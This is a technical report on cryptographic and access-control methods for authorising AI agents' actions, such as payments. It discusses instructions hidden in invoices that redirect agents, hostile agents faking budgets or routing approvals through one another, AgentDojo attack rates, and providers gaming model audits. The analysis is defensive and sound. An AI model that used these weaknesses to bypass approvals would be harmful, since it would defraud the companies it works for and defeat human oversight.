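Evidence can also come from the generator's side, because a model provider can sign the reasoning and tool calls that its model produces. If the signature covered the exact tool call, the model's name and a hash of everything the model read, it would let someone conclude that the provider's service produced this call from those inputs, and that the agent software didn't change 4,200 dollars to 42,000 on the way to the gateway. If it covered only the text of the call, an attacker could reuse it in another session.

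The provider would sign a tool call even if the model made it by following an instruction hidden in an invoice, so the signature would not make the call legitimate. Signed reasoning shows which text the model produced, but that text may leave out what led to the decision. An executor shouldn't treat either signature as an approval. The signatures are mainly useful after something has gone wrong, when they can help investigators find out whether the model or the surrounding software introduced the wrong amount.

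A company that rents a model through an intermediary has a more basic problem, because the intermediary may run a cheaper model than it claims. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify and control AI systems in use, and covers operators who lie about the model or subvert attestation. Fifteen have technical foundations in commercial use, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the operator cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

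Zhou suggests checking by replay. A verifier runs a sample of recorded requests again on the declared model and compares the answers. If a fraction ε of all answers came from another model and every check recognised them, the chance of passing n random checks would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this chance to be at least α,

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 and n = 100, ε is about 0.03, so 100 successful checks make it unlikely that more than 3% of the answers came from a different model. This helps detect a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but it gives little protection against someone who substitutes the model only once, such as to approve a very large payment.

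Replay also requires a model that gives nearly the same answer when run again on the same input. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that their reproducibility varied by a factor of 5.8.

### Proving that an action satisfied a policy

Attestation is evidence about the program that applied a rule. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that an action satisfied the rule, without revealing the private facts. For example, a company might prove to its bank that a payment is within a department's remaining budget, without telling the bank what the budget is. The bank doesn't have to trust the computer that made the proof, because nobody can feasibly construct a valid proof of a false statement.

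Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define what such a proof should establish for an agent's request. The public statement, which the gateway sees, is

x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

It contains the agent's public identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the context, the identifier of the policy version, a nonce and a time. The private witness, which only the prover sees, is

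w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c)

These are the agent's secret key, a random value, the private attributes that the policy uses (such as the budget in the budget example), the request and the context. The proof shows that the prover knows a witness that satisfies four conditions.

| Condition | Formula | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier belongs to this agent | Commit(sk, ρ) = id | Another agent uses the proof |
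| The request matches its hash | H(Encode(q)) = h_q | A proof for one payment serves for another |
| The context matches its hash | H(Encode(c)) = h_c | A proof for a test system serves for the live one |
| The policy permits the request | P(attrs, q, c) = 1 | The proof no longer shows that the request was allowed |

The proof can't show that it is being used for the first time, so the gateway keeps a record of used nonces, as with ordinary approvals. The nonce has to be part of the public statement, because otherwise an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof.

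The agent is the prover in this design, and none of the four conditions requires anyone else to have confirmed the private attributes. A hostile agent could therefore enter a false budget of a million dollars, and the proof would correctly show that 42,000 is within it. The policy can prevent this by accepting a budget only if the finance department has signed it. The proof can check that signature without revealing the budget. The gateway also has to obtain h_c from a source it trusts, or the agent can describe a context that suits it.

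The request is also less private than the word "private" suggests, because its hash contains no random value. Anyone who has the hash can guess the payment details and check each guess against it, as with any plain hash of a payment.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue informally that breaking these bindings would require breaking the proof system, the commitment or the hash, and leave full proofs to later work. They assume that the programmer has translated the policy correctly. If the company's rule limits payments per day but the program limits each payment separately, a valid proof can accompany a payment that the company meant to forbid.

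### The prototype and its measurements

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also built a prototype that covers part of this design. It uses Groth16, a widely used proof system with short proofs. The rule to be proved is written as a circuit, a fixed set of arithmetic equations called constraints. The prototype proves that the agent knows its secret and that its private attributes satisfy a policy, and it ties the proof to the hash of a whole plan of actions. The prototype doesn't include the context. The policy is built into the circuit, so the public statement contains no policy identifier.

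| Measurement, average of 20 runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Constraints in the circuit | 531 |
| Preparing the private values | 61.9 milliseconds |
| Creating the proof | 351.9 milliseconds |
| Checking the proof | 309.4 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

The times include starting the program for each run, so a gateway that stayed running would need less time. Zhou's system, part of which also uses Groth16, took 13.8 milliseconds for verification. Neither delay would matter much for a supplier payment.

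The paper lists the link between the plan and its SHA-256 hash among the conditions that the prototype proves. But computing SHA-256 inside a circuit of this kind normally takes more than 20,000 constraints, and the whole prototype has 531, so it probably computes the hash outside the proof. The proof would then still be tied to one hash, but it wouldn't show that the plan behind that hash satisfies the policy. The measurements are therefore weak evidence of how much computation the complete design would need.

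Groth16 also needs a setup procedure before first use, and anyone who kept the secret random values from that procedure could forge proofs. Like the older signature schemes, it is vulnerable to future quantum computers.

### From a proven request to the action that runs

A valid proof shows that the request behind h_q satisfied the policy. It doesn't show that the same request later ran. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández write this as

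VerifyAuth(pp, x, π) = 1 does not imply q_executed = q_authorised

where pp stands for the public parameters and π for the proof. The reason is one of timing. The agent creates the proof before the action, from a description of the request, and the mathematics has no access to what a bank or a computer does afterwards. If the gateway answered "permitted" and the agent then called the bank itself, the agent could send any payment it liked.

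The executor can close this gap as it does for ordinary approvals, by hashing the request it is about to carry out and comparing the result with h_q. That check happens outside the proof, so anyone who didn't observe it has to trust that the executor made it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest attestation of the executor or verifiable records of execution as additional evidence, and treat the problem as open.

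The facts can also change in the meantime, as they did when the manager cancelled the purchase order after the approval. Creating one proof for a whole plan to save time makes both problems worse, because more happens between the proof and the last action, and the executor has to match each action to its place in the plan.

### Fixed rules and model judgements

The prototype's policy must be a fixed set of arithmetic conditions. Checking "the amount is at most 10,000 dollars" takes only a comparison, while checking "the account is on this list" requires searching the list. Changing the logic requires compiling a new circuit.

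A language model's decision is much harder to put in this form. The model multiplies and adds billions of numbers for each word, and the proof has to cover all of that arithmetic, along with rounding and other operations that take many constraints to express because they aren't simple sums and products. The computation needed to create a proof grows with the number of constraints, so proving a model's decision takes far more computation than proving a payment limit.

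Proofs about fixed rules and proofs about model outputs also differ in what they establish. A proof that a payment was under 10,000 dollars establishes what the company cared about. If a proof shows that a particular model answered "approve", the company still has to decide whether the model was right. There is no formula for a legitimate invoice that the proof could check instead. A practical system might prove that the fixed rules were followed and use attestation to identify the model, so that an outsider could be certain that the payment was within the limit and would know which model judged the rest.

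### Certificates for models that nobody may inspect

A company could try to supply the missing evidence about the model's quality with another proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a provider keeps its model secret but proves that the model scores well on an auditor's test data. The provider also publishes a commitment to the model and proves, for each later decision, that the committed model produced the answer, so it can't switch to another model after the audit.

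Luck and colleagues found that such a certificate can be almost worthless even when every proof is correct. If the provider sees the audit data before committing to its model, it can construct training data that makes the model do well on the audit and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. The provider can do this without lying about the training procedure or replacing the model afterwards, so commitments and proofs don't reveal it. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reveal it either.

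The team examined nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Some of the six papers don't describe the audit in enough detail for a firm verdict, but they suggest using public test data, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The mathematics of these schemes is sound, but it only proves a statement about one set of data, and a customer wants to know about future cases.

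The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor tests it on data the provider has never seen. Luck and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a model that passes such an audit also has the certified property on new data of the same kind, up to a small error. The auditor can't safely reuse the test data once a provider has learned much of it, so each audit needs a new sample.

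For a payment validator, the auditor would need newly collected invoices whose correct treatment is already known. The guarantee would then cover only new invoices of the same kind as those in the sample. A hostile generator can search for the rare invoice that the validator misclassifies, so a certified accuracy of 99% on ordinary invoices doesn't limit how often it would succeed.

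## Approvals that outsiders can verify

The executor needs the approval to pay supplier A 4,200 dollars only once, just before it pays. Other people may ask for it months later. If the company disputes a payment, the bank may want to know whether the company authorised it. Supplier A may want proof that an order was approved before it makes anything custom, and an auditor may want to see that a manager approved every payment above some limit. If the manager denies having approved a payment, a court may have to decide. These people usually can't inspect the company's systems, and they may have good reason not to trust whoever runs them.

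A company that only wants to stop its agent from making unapproved payments doesn't need this kind of proof.

### Who could have fabricated the record

If an auditor asks the company to show that the finance manager approved the payment, the evidence it can offer depends on how it recorded the approval.

| Record of the approval | Who could have fabricated it | What the auditor needs to check it |
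|---|---|---|
| Row in a database | Anyone able to write to the database, such as an administrator | Trust in the company |
| MAC | Anyone with the shared key, including the validator and the executor | The secret key |
| Signature, key on the company's server | Anyone who controls the server | The public key |
| Signature, key on the manager's phone | The manager, or someone who can unlock the phone | The public key |

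The MAC is little better than the database row for this purpose. The company could give the auditor the secret key, but then the auditor could make tags too, so a tag would prove nothing to anyone who suspected the auditor.

A signature is strong evidence against the key holder but weak evidence for them. If supplier A has an approval signed with the company's key, the company can't plausibly claim that supplier A made it up. But if the company shows the auditor an approval signed on its own server, it could have signed and backdated that approval the day before the audit. Keeping the key on the manager's phone helps because the company can't sign without the manager.

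When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the signature with a MAC in the formal model of ASU, the only property lost was non-repudiation, the ability to prove to a third party who approved an action. The model represents this third party as a judge who has only the user's public key. The judge accepts a record only if the user's phone signed that exact action hash and approval identifier. This holds even if the web page that requested the signature was dishonest, provided that the agent couldn't register its own passkey. Checking a stored ASU record takes about 0.14 milliseconds and doesn't require contacting the gateway.

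Ordinary agent software lacks signed approval records that a third party could verify. Kodathala and colleagues found none in the ten runtimes they audited, though they read the programming interfaces and did not run an experiment. A developer who wants evidence for an auditor has to build a separate feature to produce it.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A purchase by an agent can involve a shop, a wallet, a card network and a payment processor, none of which can see what the user told the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them signed documents called mandates. Google released version 0.2 on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. It also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, as it explains in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol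 to the FIDO Alliance*. The Alliance is using AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard as the starting point for its own specifications, so AP2 is not yet a FIDO standard.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and prices.
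2. The shopping agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate.
3. A "trusted surface", a program that may not use a language model, displays both to the user, authenticates the user and signs them.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then starts the payment. Its payment processor makes sure that the token is for this checkout.
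6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt containing the hash of the mandate they acted on.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* define the fields:

| Field | Mandate | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `checkout_jwt` | Checkout | The whole checkout with the merchant's signature |
| `checkout_hash` | Checkout | The hash of that signed checkout |
| `transaction_id` | Payment | The same hash, which links the two mandates |
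| `payee` | Payment | The merchant's identifier, name and, optionally, website |
| `payment_amount` | Payment | A whole number of cents (or the equivalent) and the currency |
| `payment_instrument` | Payment | The card or account to charge |
| `execution_date` | Payment (optional) | When to pay, if not immediately |
| `iat`, `exp` | Both (optional) | Creation and expiry times |

In the specification's examples, the signed data around a completed mandate also include an audience and a nonce, with the same purpose as in an ordinary approval. Expiry is optional here, so a shop or wallet that wants to limit how long a mandate stays valid may have to set its own rule.

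The wallet gets a hash of the checkout and doesn't need to see what the user is buying. It could still try to guess, for example by asking the merchant to sign likely baskets and comparing the hashes. AP2 therefore requires merchants to use a signature scheme that produces a different signature each time, and it rules out Ed25519, which always gives the same signature for the same data. The randomness hides the basket much as the random value r does in a commitment. AP2 suggests ECDSA, but a common deterministic variant of ECDSA wouldn't give this protection.

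To settle a dispute, someone verifies both mandates, recomputes the hash of the checkout and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. AP2 treats the result as evidence of what the user and each company saw. However, the signature covers the mandate and not the screen, so it doesn't prove what the user saw. The specification also doesn't define how long each company must keep its documents or how others can obtain them. A bank with only the Payment Mandate would have to ask the merchant or the agent for the basket.

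### Purchases while the user is away

A user may instead ask the agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below 100 dollars. The user approves "open" mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. An outsider can verify that the purchase was within the limits, but the user never approved those particular shoes. If the agent buys a pair for 99 dollars and the user dislikes them, the merchant can still use the mandates to show that the purchase was within the user's limits.

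The signature on a user's mandates may belong to the agent's provider instead of the user. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a model in which the trusted surface signs with the provider's key. An outsider must then trust the provider that the user agreed, because the provider could have produced the mandate alone. The signature may satisfy a merchant who trusts the provider, but it is poor evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider.

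Kodathala and colleagues tested the reference code for version 0.2.0, and it rejected every attack they ran on the link between a mandate and a payment. A misleading payee name didn't redirect the money, because the code compares the merchant's identifier. A mandate for one payee or currency couldn't be used for another.

The tests did find a weakness in how budgets are enforced. If the user sets a budget of 1,000 dollars, the agent could make two payments of 800 dollars each unless the surrounding software stores the running total and supplies it to the check. The specification requires this total, but the reference code leaves whoever installs it to keep track. Enforcing single use poses the same problem, because a signature can't record how much of a permission has already been used.

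AP2 also forbids a shopping agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. A hostile agent could ignore that rule, so someone else has to enforce it. The credential provider is well placed to do so because the agent needs a new token from it for each payment.

The specification is itself inconsistent about how to write spending limits. It defines the maximum of a price range as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. The example is probably a mistake, but a program that read a limit of 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would allow a hundred times the intended spending, and the user's signature would still be valid.

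### Authorisation receipts

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for approvals of any kind, including approval of the invoice payment. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., and the document describes the company's own protocol. It is an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026 and is not a standard. The "Standards Track" label on its first page indicates the status the author hopes it will reach.

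The draft has one or more people approve an action, each with their own key. Afterwards, the system assembles a receipt with these parts:

| Part | Contents for the invoice payment |
|---|---|
| Action | The payee, amount, currency, proposing agent, policy and time |
| Context, one for each approver | Hashes of the action and policy, the approver's identifier, audience, nonce and validity period |
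| Sign-off | The approver's signature on the hash of the context, the type of key and the time |
| Consumption record | When the system marked the approval as spent |
| Log proof | Evidence that a log includes the receipt |
| Key proof | The approver's entry in a directory of public keys |

An auditor can check all of this without a network connection. The auditor recomputes the hashes, verifies the signatures, and confirms that there were enough approvers, that the agent wasn't one of them, and that the times fall within the validity period. None of these steps uses a secret key, because Schrock excludes MACs from anything a third party has to verify. Refusals are also signed, so a manager can later prove they refused.

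When a payment needs two approvers, each context in the current format also contains the same random value, which identifies that round of approval. Without it, someone could combine the manager's signature from an abandoned request with the director's signature from a later one for the same payment.

The receipt doesn't show that the bank made the payment or that the approver's key is still valid. The draft also allows a weak form of installation in which payments go through whether or not anyone has approved them, and receipts serve only as documentation. In such an installation, a receipt for one payment is no evidence that the system would have stopped an unapproved one.

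The auditor also has to know whose key it is. A service that runs approvals for a company can't forge the manager's signature, but if it controls the directory, it can enter its own key under the manager's name. The draft therefore requires the company to sign the directory or have someone else confirm each new entry. This protects the company from the service, but the manager is still exposed to the company, which could add a false key in the same way.

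Schrock reports that the reference software doesn't yet apply the rule for directories signed only by the service. Three verification programs in different languages agree on the published test cases, but they come from the same project. A separately written program passed 164 cases in July 2026, before the current set existed. Others can evidently implement the format, but there is little evidence yet about how it performs in use.

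### A signature and a person's consent

Even with an honest directory, a receipt shows only that the manager's key was used to sign, and the manager may have misunderstood what it was signing. In the Bybit theft, the executives' signatures were genuine, so a perfect receipt would have proved that they approved the transfer and might have made their position worse.

The proofs about ASU also separate consent from the question of which key signed. They need assumptions about the page and the user's attention only to prove consent.

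Schrock calls a misleading display "the gravest risk in this protocol". An optional field lets the approver's signature cover a hash of the text that the signing program was supposed to display. If the company disputes the payment, an auditor can compare that text with the action. This can reveal that the program prepared the wrong text, but not that the screen was compromised or that the manager didn't read it. For high-value payments, the draft also requires a second display that the approval service doesn't control. It suggests that companies watch for people who sign within seconds or never refuse, and run agreed drills in which the display doesn't match the action.

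Some companies propose stronger evidence that a person was present. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that iProov, which sells face verification, has released open-source software that asks for a live face along with the approval. Its chief technology officer argued that a passkey alone can't show whether a person or an agent used it. This concern is reasonable when the passkey is on the agent's own machine, but less so when it is on a phone that asks for a fingerprint. A live face makes it more likely that the manager was present, but the manager could still have misread the amount.

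### Logs that reveal changes

A signature also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the signed record. If the manager signed a refusal and the company paid anyway, the company might want to delete the refusal. A tamper-evident log makes the deletion harder to hide.

The simplest kind is a hash chain. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ C(eᵢ))

If someone alters or removes an old entry, every later hash changes. But whoever runs the log can recompute those hashes, so the hash chain protects only against people who can't replace the whole log. An outsider who kept yesterday's last hash could detect the replacement. ASU adds a secret key to its chain, which keeps others from rebuilding it. The gateway's operator could still rebuild the chain but couldn't forge the phone signatures it contains.

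Proving that one entry belongs to a long chain means supplying every later entry, or at least its hash. A Merkle tree shortens this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. For four approvals with hashes a, b, c and d, that last hash, called the root, is

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the log contains a, the company supplies b and H(c ‖ d). The auditor computes the root and compares it with the one the log's operator signed. Schrock's sample receipt comes from a log of 90,210 entries, where such a proof needs at most 17 hashes. The other entries stay private. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in last month's, in the same order.

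The operator could still keep two logs, one with the refusal to show the auditor and one without it to show the bank. Both would pass every check. To detect this, the auditor and the bank have to compare the roots they received, or have independent witnesses sign each root. Schrock points out that several programs under one operator don't count as independent witnesses.

An early root is also useful if someone steals the manager's key. The thief could sign an approval in June and date it March, and the signature would still verify. A root from March that an outsider has kept can prove that a genuine approval existed then. If a party needs to know the order of events and has no such evidence, the draft requires the verifier to report that it can't determine their order.

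### Events that no log contains

All these methods protect entries already in the log. If the executor pays supplier A and never writes an entry, the chain and the tree are still valid.

Records can go missing without any dishonesty. The ledger in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* lost 9.66% to 31.32% of its records when several programs wrote to it at once. The main benchmark ran one action at a time, and the log was complete for every action, so that test alone would not have revealed the fault. Some lines were also incomplete, and the software that read the ledger skipped malformed lines without a warning.

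A hash chain might not have revealed the missing records. If two programs read the same last hash and one overwrites the other's new entry, the surviving entry still follows correctly from the one before it. Numbering entries helps only if an entry gets its number before it is lost.

A better check compares the log with a record that someone else keeps. The bank's statement lists every payment from the account, so a payment without an approval in the log means the log lost an entry or someone bypassed the executor. Many actions leave no such outside record. If an agent reads a confidential file, for example, the missing log entry may have been the only record.

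### What NIST had settled by late 2026

The US standards body NIST had not yet decided what evidence an agent's actions should leave. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the subject in February 2026 and received about 650 responses, many with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's report on a talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, at the FIDO Alliance's 2026 conference. He said standards are normally much more mature by the time the centre starts such work.

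In August, NIST said it was already seeing a problem with people giving their own credentials to their agents. Its later summary of responses reported that more respondents favoured extending existing standards than designing new ones. NIST planned to begin with basic requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who had delegated a task to them. It also wanted to avoid rules that would wear people out with requests for consent.

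The law is also unsettled. At the same conference, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said that people whose agents make fraudulent online purchases currently depend on credit card rules. A large body of law also covers acting for someone else, but it was written with human representatives such as estate agents in mind.

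## Comparison with ordinary access control

The existing standards that NIST's respondents tended to favour are based on access control ideas from the 1970s and 1980s, and some already do part of what a bound approval does. A company that wants to pay supplier A safely may therefore need fewer new mechanisms than the earlier designs suggest.

### Lists, roles and capabilities

In 1972 a panel advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Its report, written by Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes permissions as a matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or program that acts), each column is an object (such as a file or device), and the cells contain the permitted operations. For the invoice, part of the matrix might look like this:

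| | Invoice folder | Purchase orders | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read | Read | Pay |
| Finance clerk | Read | Read | Pay |
| Purchasing manager | Read | Read, change | None |

A computer can store this matrix by column or by row. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines an access control list as a list of those authorised to use an object, which is one column. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names, so a program's capabilities make up its row. A system that uses lists has to know who is asking, while one that uses capabilities only has to examine the ticket.

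A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "accounts payable", which an administrator can give to a new clerk in one step. Agents can have roles too, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that role-based policies commonly grant authority for a whole session instead of for one task or call.

All three methods let the agent pay supplier A 4,200 dollars, but they also let it pay a stranger 42,000 dollars, because the cell contains only the word "pay". A designer can narrow the permission, for example to payments of up to 5,000 dollars to supplier A's account. Anderson's matrix doesn't restrict what counts as an object, so it could even have a column for a single payment of 4,200 dollars for INV_42.

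An approval bound to one action is in effect a matrix entry of this kind. The validator creates it shortly before the payment, and the executor deletes it afterwards. Administrators can't write such entries in advance, because they don't know which invoices will arrive.

### The confused deputy

A program with a broad permission can also misuse it on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write to the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

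The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, but it had no way to state which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

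Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, because a capability both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give, and could not direct the output there by giving only the file's name.

An agent that pays invoices is a deputy too. It acts for an employee, holds the company's permission to pay, and reads an account number that an outsider supplied. If the employee gives it a capability to pay only supplier A, a stranger's account number hidden in the invoice doesn't give the agent permission to pay that account.

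Capabilities give weaker protection when the agent properly holds them for fifty suppliers. Hardy's compiler would always have used the capability its code specified, but a planted instruction can lead a language model to choose the wrong one, so money meant for supplier A might go to supplier B.

AGENTCAP, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, therefore also checks where the choice came from. It records which sources supplied each value, and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content. It accepts a recipient the user named, even if the invoice repeats the name. This works only if the company labels its sources correctly.

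### The reference monitor and separation of duties

Anderson uses the term reference monitor for the idea that a system checks every use of a program, file or device against what the user is authorised to do. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. GCOS III suspended the hardware's memory check whenever it ran in its privileged state. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine completely.

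In the invoice example, the executor is the reference monitor for the bank account. Comparing a hash and verifying a signature take little code, so people can test it thoroughly. The whole implementation in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules. A language model can't meet the third requirement, because nobody knows how to test one completely. This is a good reason to let a model judge the payment only if a small program enforces the result.

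In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about protecting secrets, which was the Air Force's main concern. They built a security model from two established accounting practices. The first is the well-formed transaction, where people change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent. The second is separation of duties, where different people carry out different parts of an operation.

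Their example of the second practice closely resembles the invoice payment. One person authorises the purchase order, others record the arrival of the goods and the invoice, and another authorises the payment. The records match what happened if each person does their part honestly, and fraud requires several people to conspire. Their model stores permissions as combinations of a user, a program and the data that the program may change. For the invoice, the agent could run only the program that proposes payments, and the validator only the one that approves them.

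That fixed division keeps the agent from approving anything. Companies often use a more flexible rule for people, which lets a clerk propose some payments and approve others, but never approve their own. The system must then record who proposed each payment. The rule also assumes that the parties are independent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an industry warning that agents can get around the rule by routing approvals through one another.

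Neither Clark and Wilson's model nor a reference monitor requires signed approvals. A company could enforce both with ordinary logins and a database.

### From a standing permission to one payment

Most online services use OAuth, a standard for letting one program act for a user at another service. The service issues a token, and a bearer token works for whoever presents it. An agent with a one-hour payment token can pay any number of accounts in that hour. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, call this ability to cause more than one operation "reusable authority". They cite an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for agents, 520 of which leaked credentials.

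Some tokens work only if the holder also proves possession of a key. This stops a thief who has copied just the token, but not a compromised agent, which also has the key.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, make the permission much narrower. The program uses structured data to request a specific action, such as one payment of 4,200 dollars to supplier A's account. However, Yu and colleagues note that the resulting token still goes to the program that requested it. The bank has to enforce the details and record that the agent has already used the token.

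With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the service asks for the user's consent on a separate device, so the agent doesn't handle the answer. IBM describes a product it built on CIBA with Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, and the login company Auth0. When an agent proposes a high-risk action, the responsible person receives a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, that person must also tap a hardware key.

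IBM presents the tap as proof that a specific person authorised the action. The tap proves that someone with the key was present, but it is evidence about this transfer only if the key signs data that include the transfer. Kodathala and colleagues point out that CIBA combined with Rich Authorization Requests issues a bearer token, not the user's signature over the details. The details also come from the system requesting approval, so a dishonest system could misdescribe the transfer.

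Signed capabilities put the limits into the token. In AGENTCAP's banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already hold permission to read the balance. The token specifies the action and the resource (here, transfers from the bank account), but has no field for the amount or the payee. AGENTCAP checks the payee before it issues the token, then apparently relies on a trusted wrapper around the agent's tools to send the same call to the gateway. The resulting permission is much narrower than an hour of payments, but still a little broader than approval for one exact payment.

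AGENTCAP reduced the share of successful AgentDojo attacks from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o, and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, which is a gap in the policy rather than in the tokens.

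An agent can also pass on a signed capability in reduced form. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give the example of a user who grants a coordinating agent 5,000 dollars for a holiday. The coordinator grants 1,500 dollars of this to an agent that books flights. The airline can check from the signatures that each step only narrowed the permission. But every grant can pass this check even if the coordinator's grants total more than 5,000 dollars, so somebody still has to add up the spending. The paper proposes the scheme but reports no tests of how well it works.

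### Delegating one use of a secret

The protocol by Yu and colleagues, SUDP, delegates one use of the bank token without giving the agent the token. The token belongs to a custodian, which stores it in encrypted form. For the invoice, it works like this:

1. The agent proposes an operation o, which contains the action, the parties who may carry it out or receive anything from it, the expiry time and the number of permitted uses.
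2. The custodian sends o to the finance manager's device with a fresh random value r.
3. The manager reviews o. The device then signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where the label marks the signature as belonging to SUDP, and derives a key W.
4. The device sends o, r, the signature and W to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
5. The custodian checks them and uses W to unlock the bank token. It then makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

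The signature does the same job as in the approvals described earlier. The key W adds a new restriction. An ordinary gateway can use its bank token at any time, but SUDP's custodian needs the manager's device first. An attacker who copies the custodian's disk gets only encrypted data, but one who reads its memory during a payment can still get the token. Yu and colleagues rely on protected hardware to prevent that.

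SUDP can permit a single use, for a payment, or unlimited uses, for low-risk work such as reading an inbox. It can therefore also issue standing permissions, and its name alone doesn't show how narrow a particular permission is.

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define, and protected hardware provides the seventh. Their comparison with other systems uses their own definitions and ratings. They report that the protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call. Nobody seems to have tested SUDP in practice beyond that measurement, and Kodathala and colleagues say it has no empirical evaluation.

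### Would a lookup do the same job?

A company that runs a single gateway may reasonably doubt that it needs signatures. The sceptic's argument has three premises:

1. One trusted gateway validates the payment, stores it and carries it out.
2. When the agent asks for the payment to go ahead, the gateway can look up what it approved.
3. A signature would only repeat what the gateway's own record already shows.

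If all three are true, the conclusion follows. For example, the gateway's database might have a row with the number 118, the payment to supplier A, and the status "approved, unused". The agent sends 118, and the gateway pays exactly what the row specifies. The agent can't change the row, so the gateway doesn't need to compare a hash.

The word "trusted" in the first premise has to cover the database as well as the program. An administrator who can edit rows but can't change the program could still replace supplier A's account number or mark an unapproved payment as approved. If the gateway first verified a signature from the manager's phone, it would reject the altered row. An attacker who controlled the program could skip that check and use the bank token directly, although SUDP would still protect a token that nobody had unlocked.

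Experiments by Kodathala and colleagues support the sceptic. They compared their full design, ASU, with a version that had no phone or signature and displayed the same trusted card on the agent's own machine. The gateway still carried out the stored call. They wrote 28 scenarios with a hostile agent and ran each with five kinds of simulated approver. The unsigned version gave the same result as ASU in 137 of the 140 combinations, and in every comparison on AgentDojo.

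The three exceptions were scenarios in which the agent tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient, and they had nothing to do with signatures or phones. ASU let approvers allow similar actions in future, an option the unsigned version lacked. This option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for an approver who sometimes missed details, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless approver, because carelessly approving a permission also approved its later uses.

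The defence of the full design is that the simulated attackers controlled the agent but never the display on its machine, so a confirmation there was bound to work as well as one on a phone. The experiment shows that the signature wasn't what stopped these attacks, but it didn't test what happens when someone alters the screen, as in the Bybit theft. Kodathala and colleagues consider the second device worthwhile when the agent's machine may be compromised or when someone else may later need proof of the approval.

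### When the executor can't look it up

The second premise fails more often than the first. Suppose the validator and executor are separate programs in the same company, and the untrusted agent carries the approval between them. If the executor can read the validator's records, the agent only needs to carry the number 118, and the executor can still look up the approval. Cryptography is necessary only if the executor can't read those records, because the agent then has to carry the contents of the approval and the executor needs a way to detect changes. A MAC is enough for this, provided that the agent doesn't have the key.

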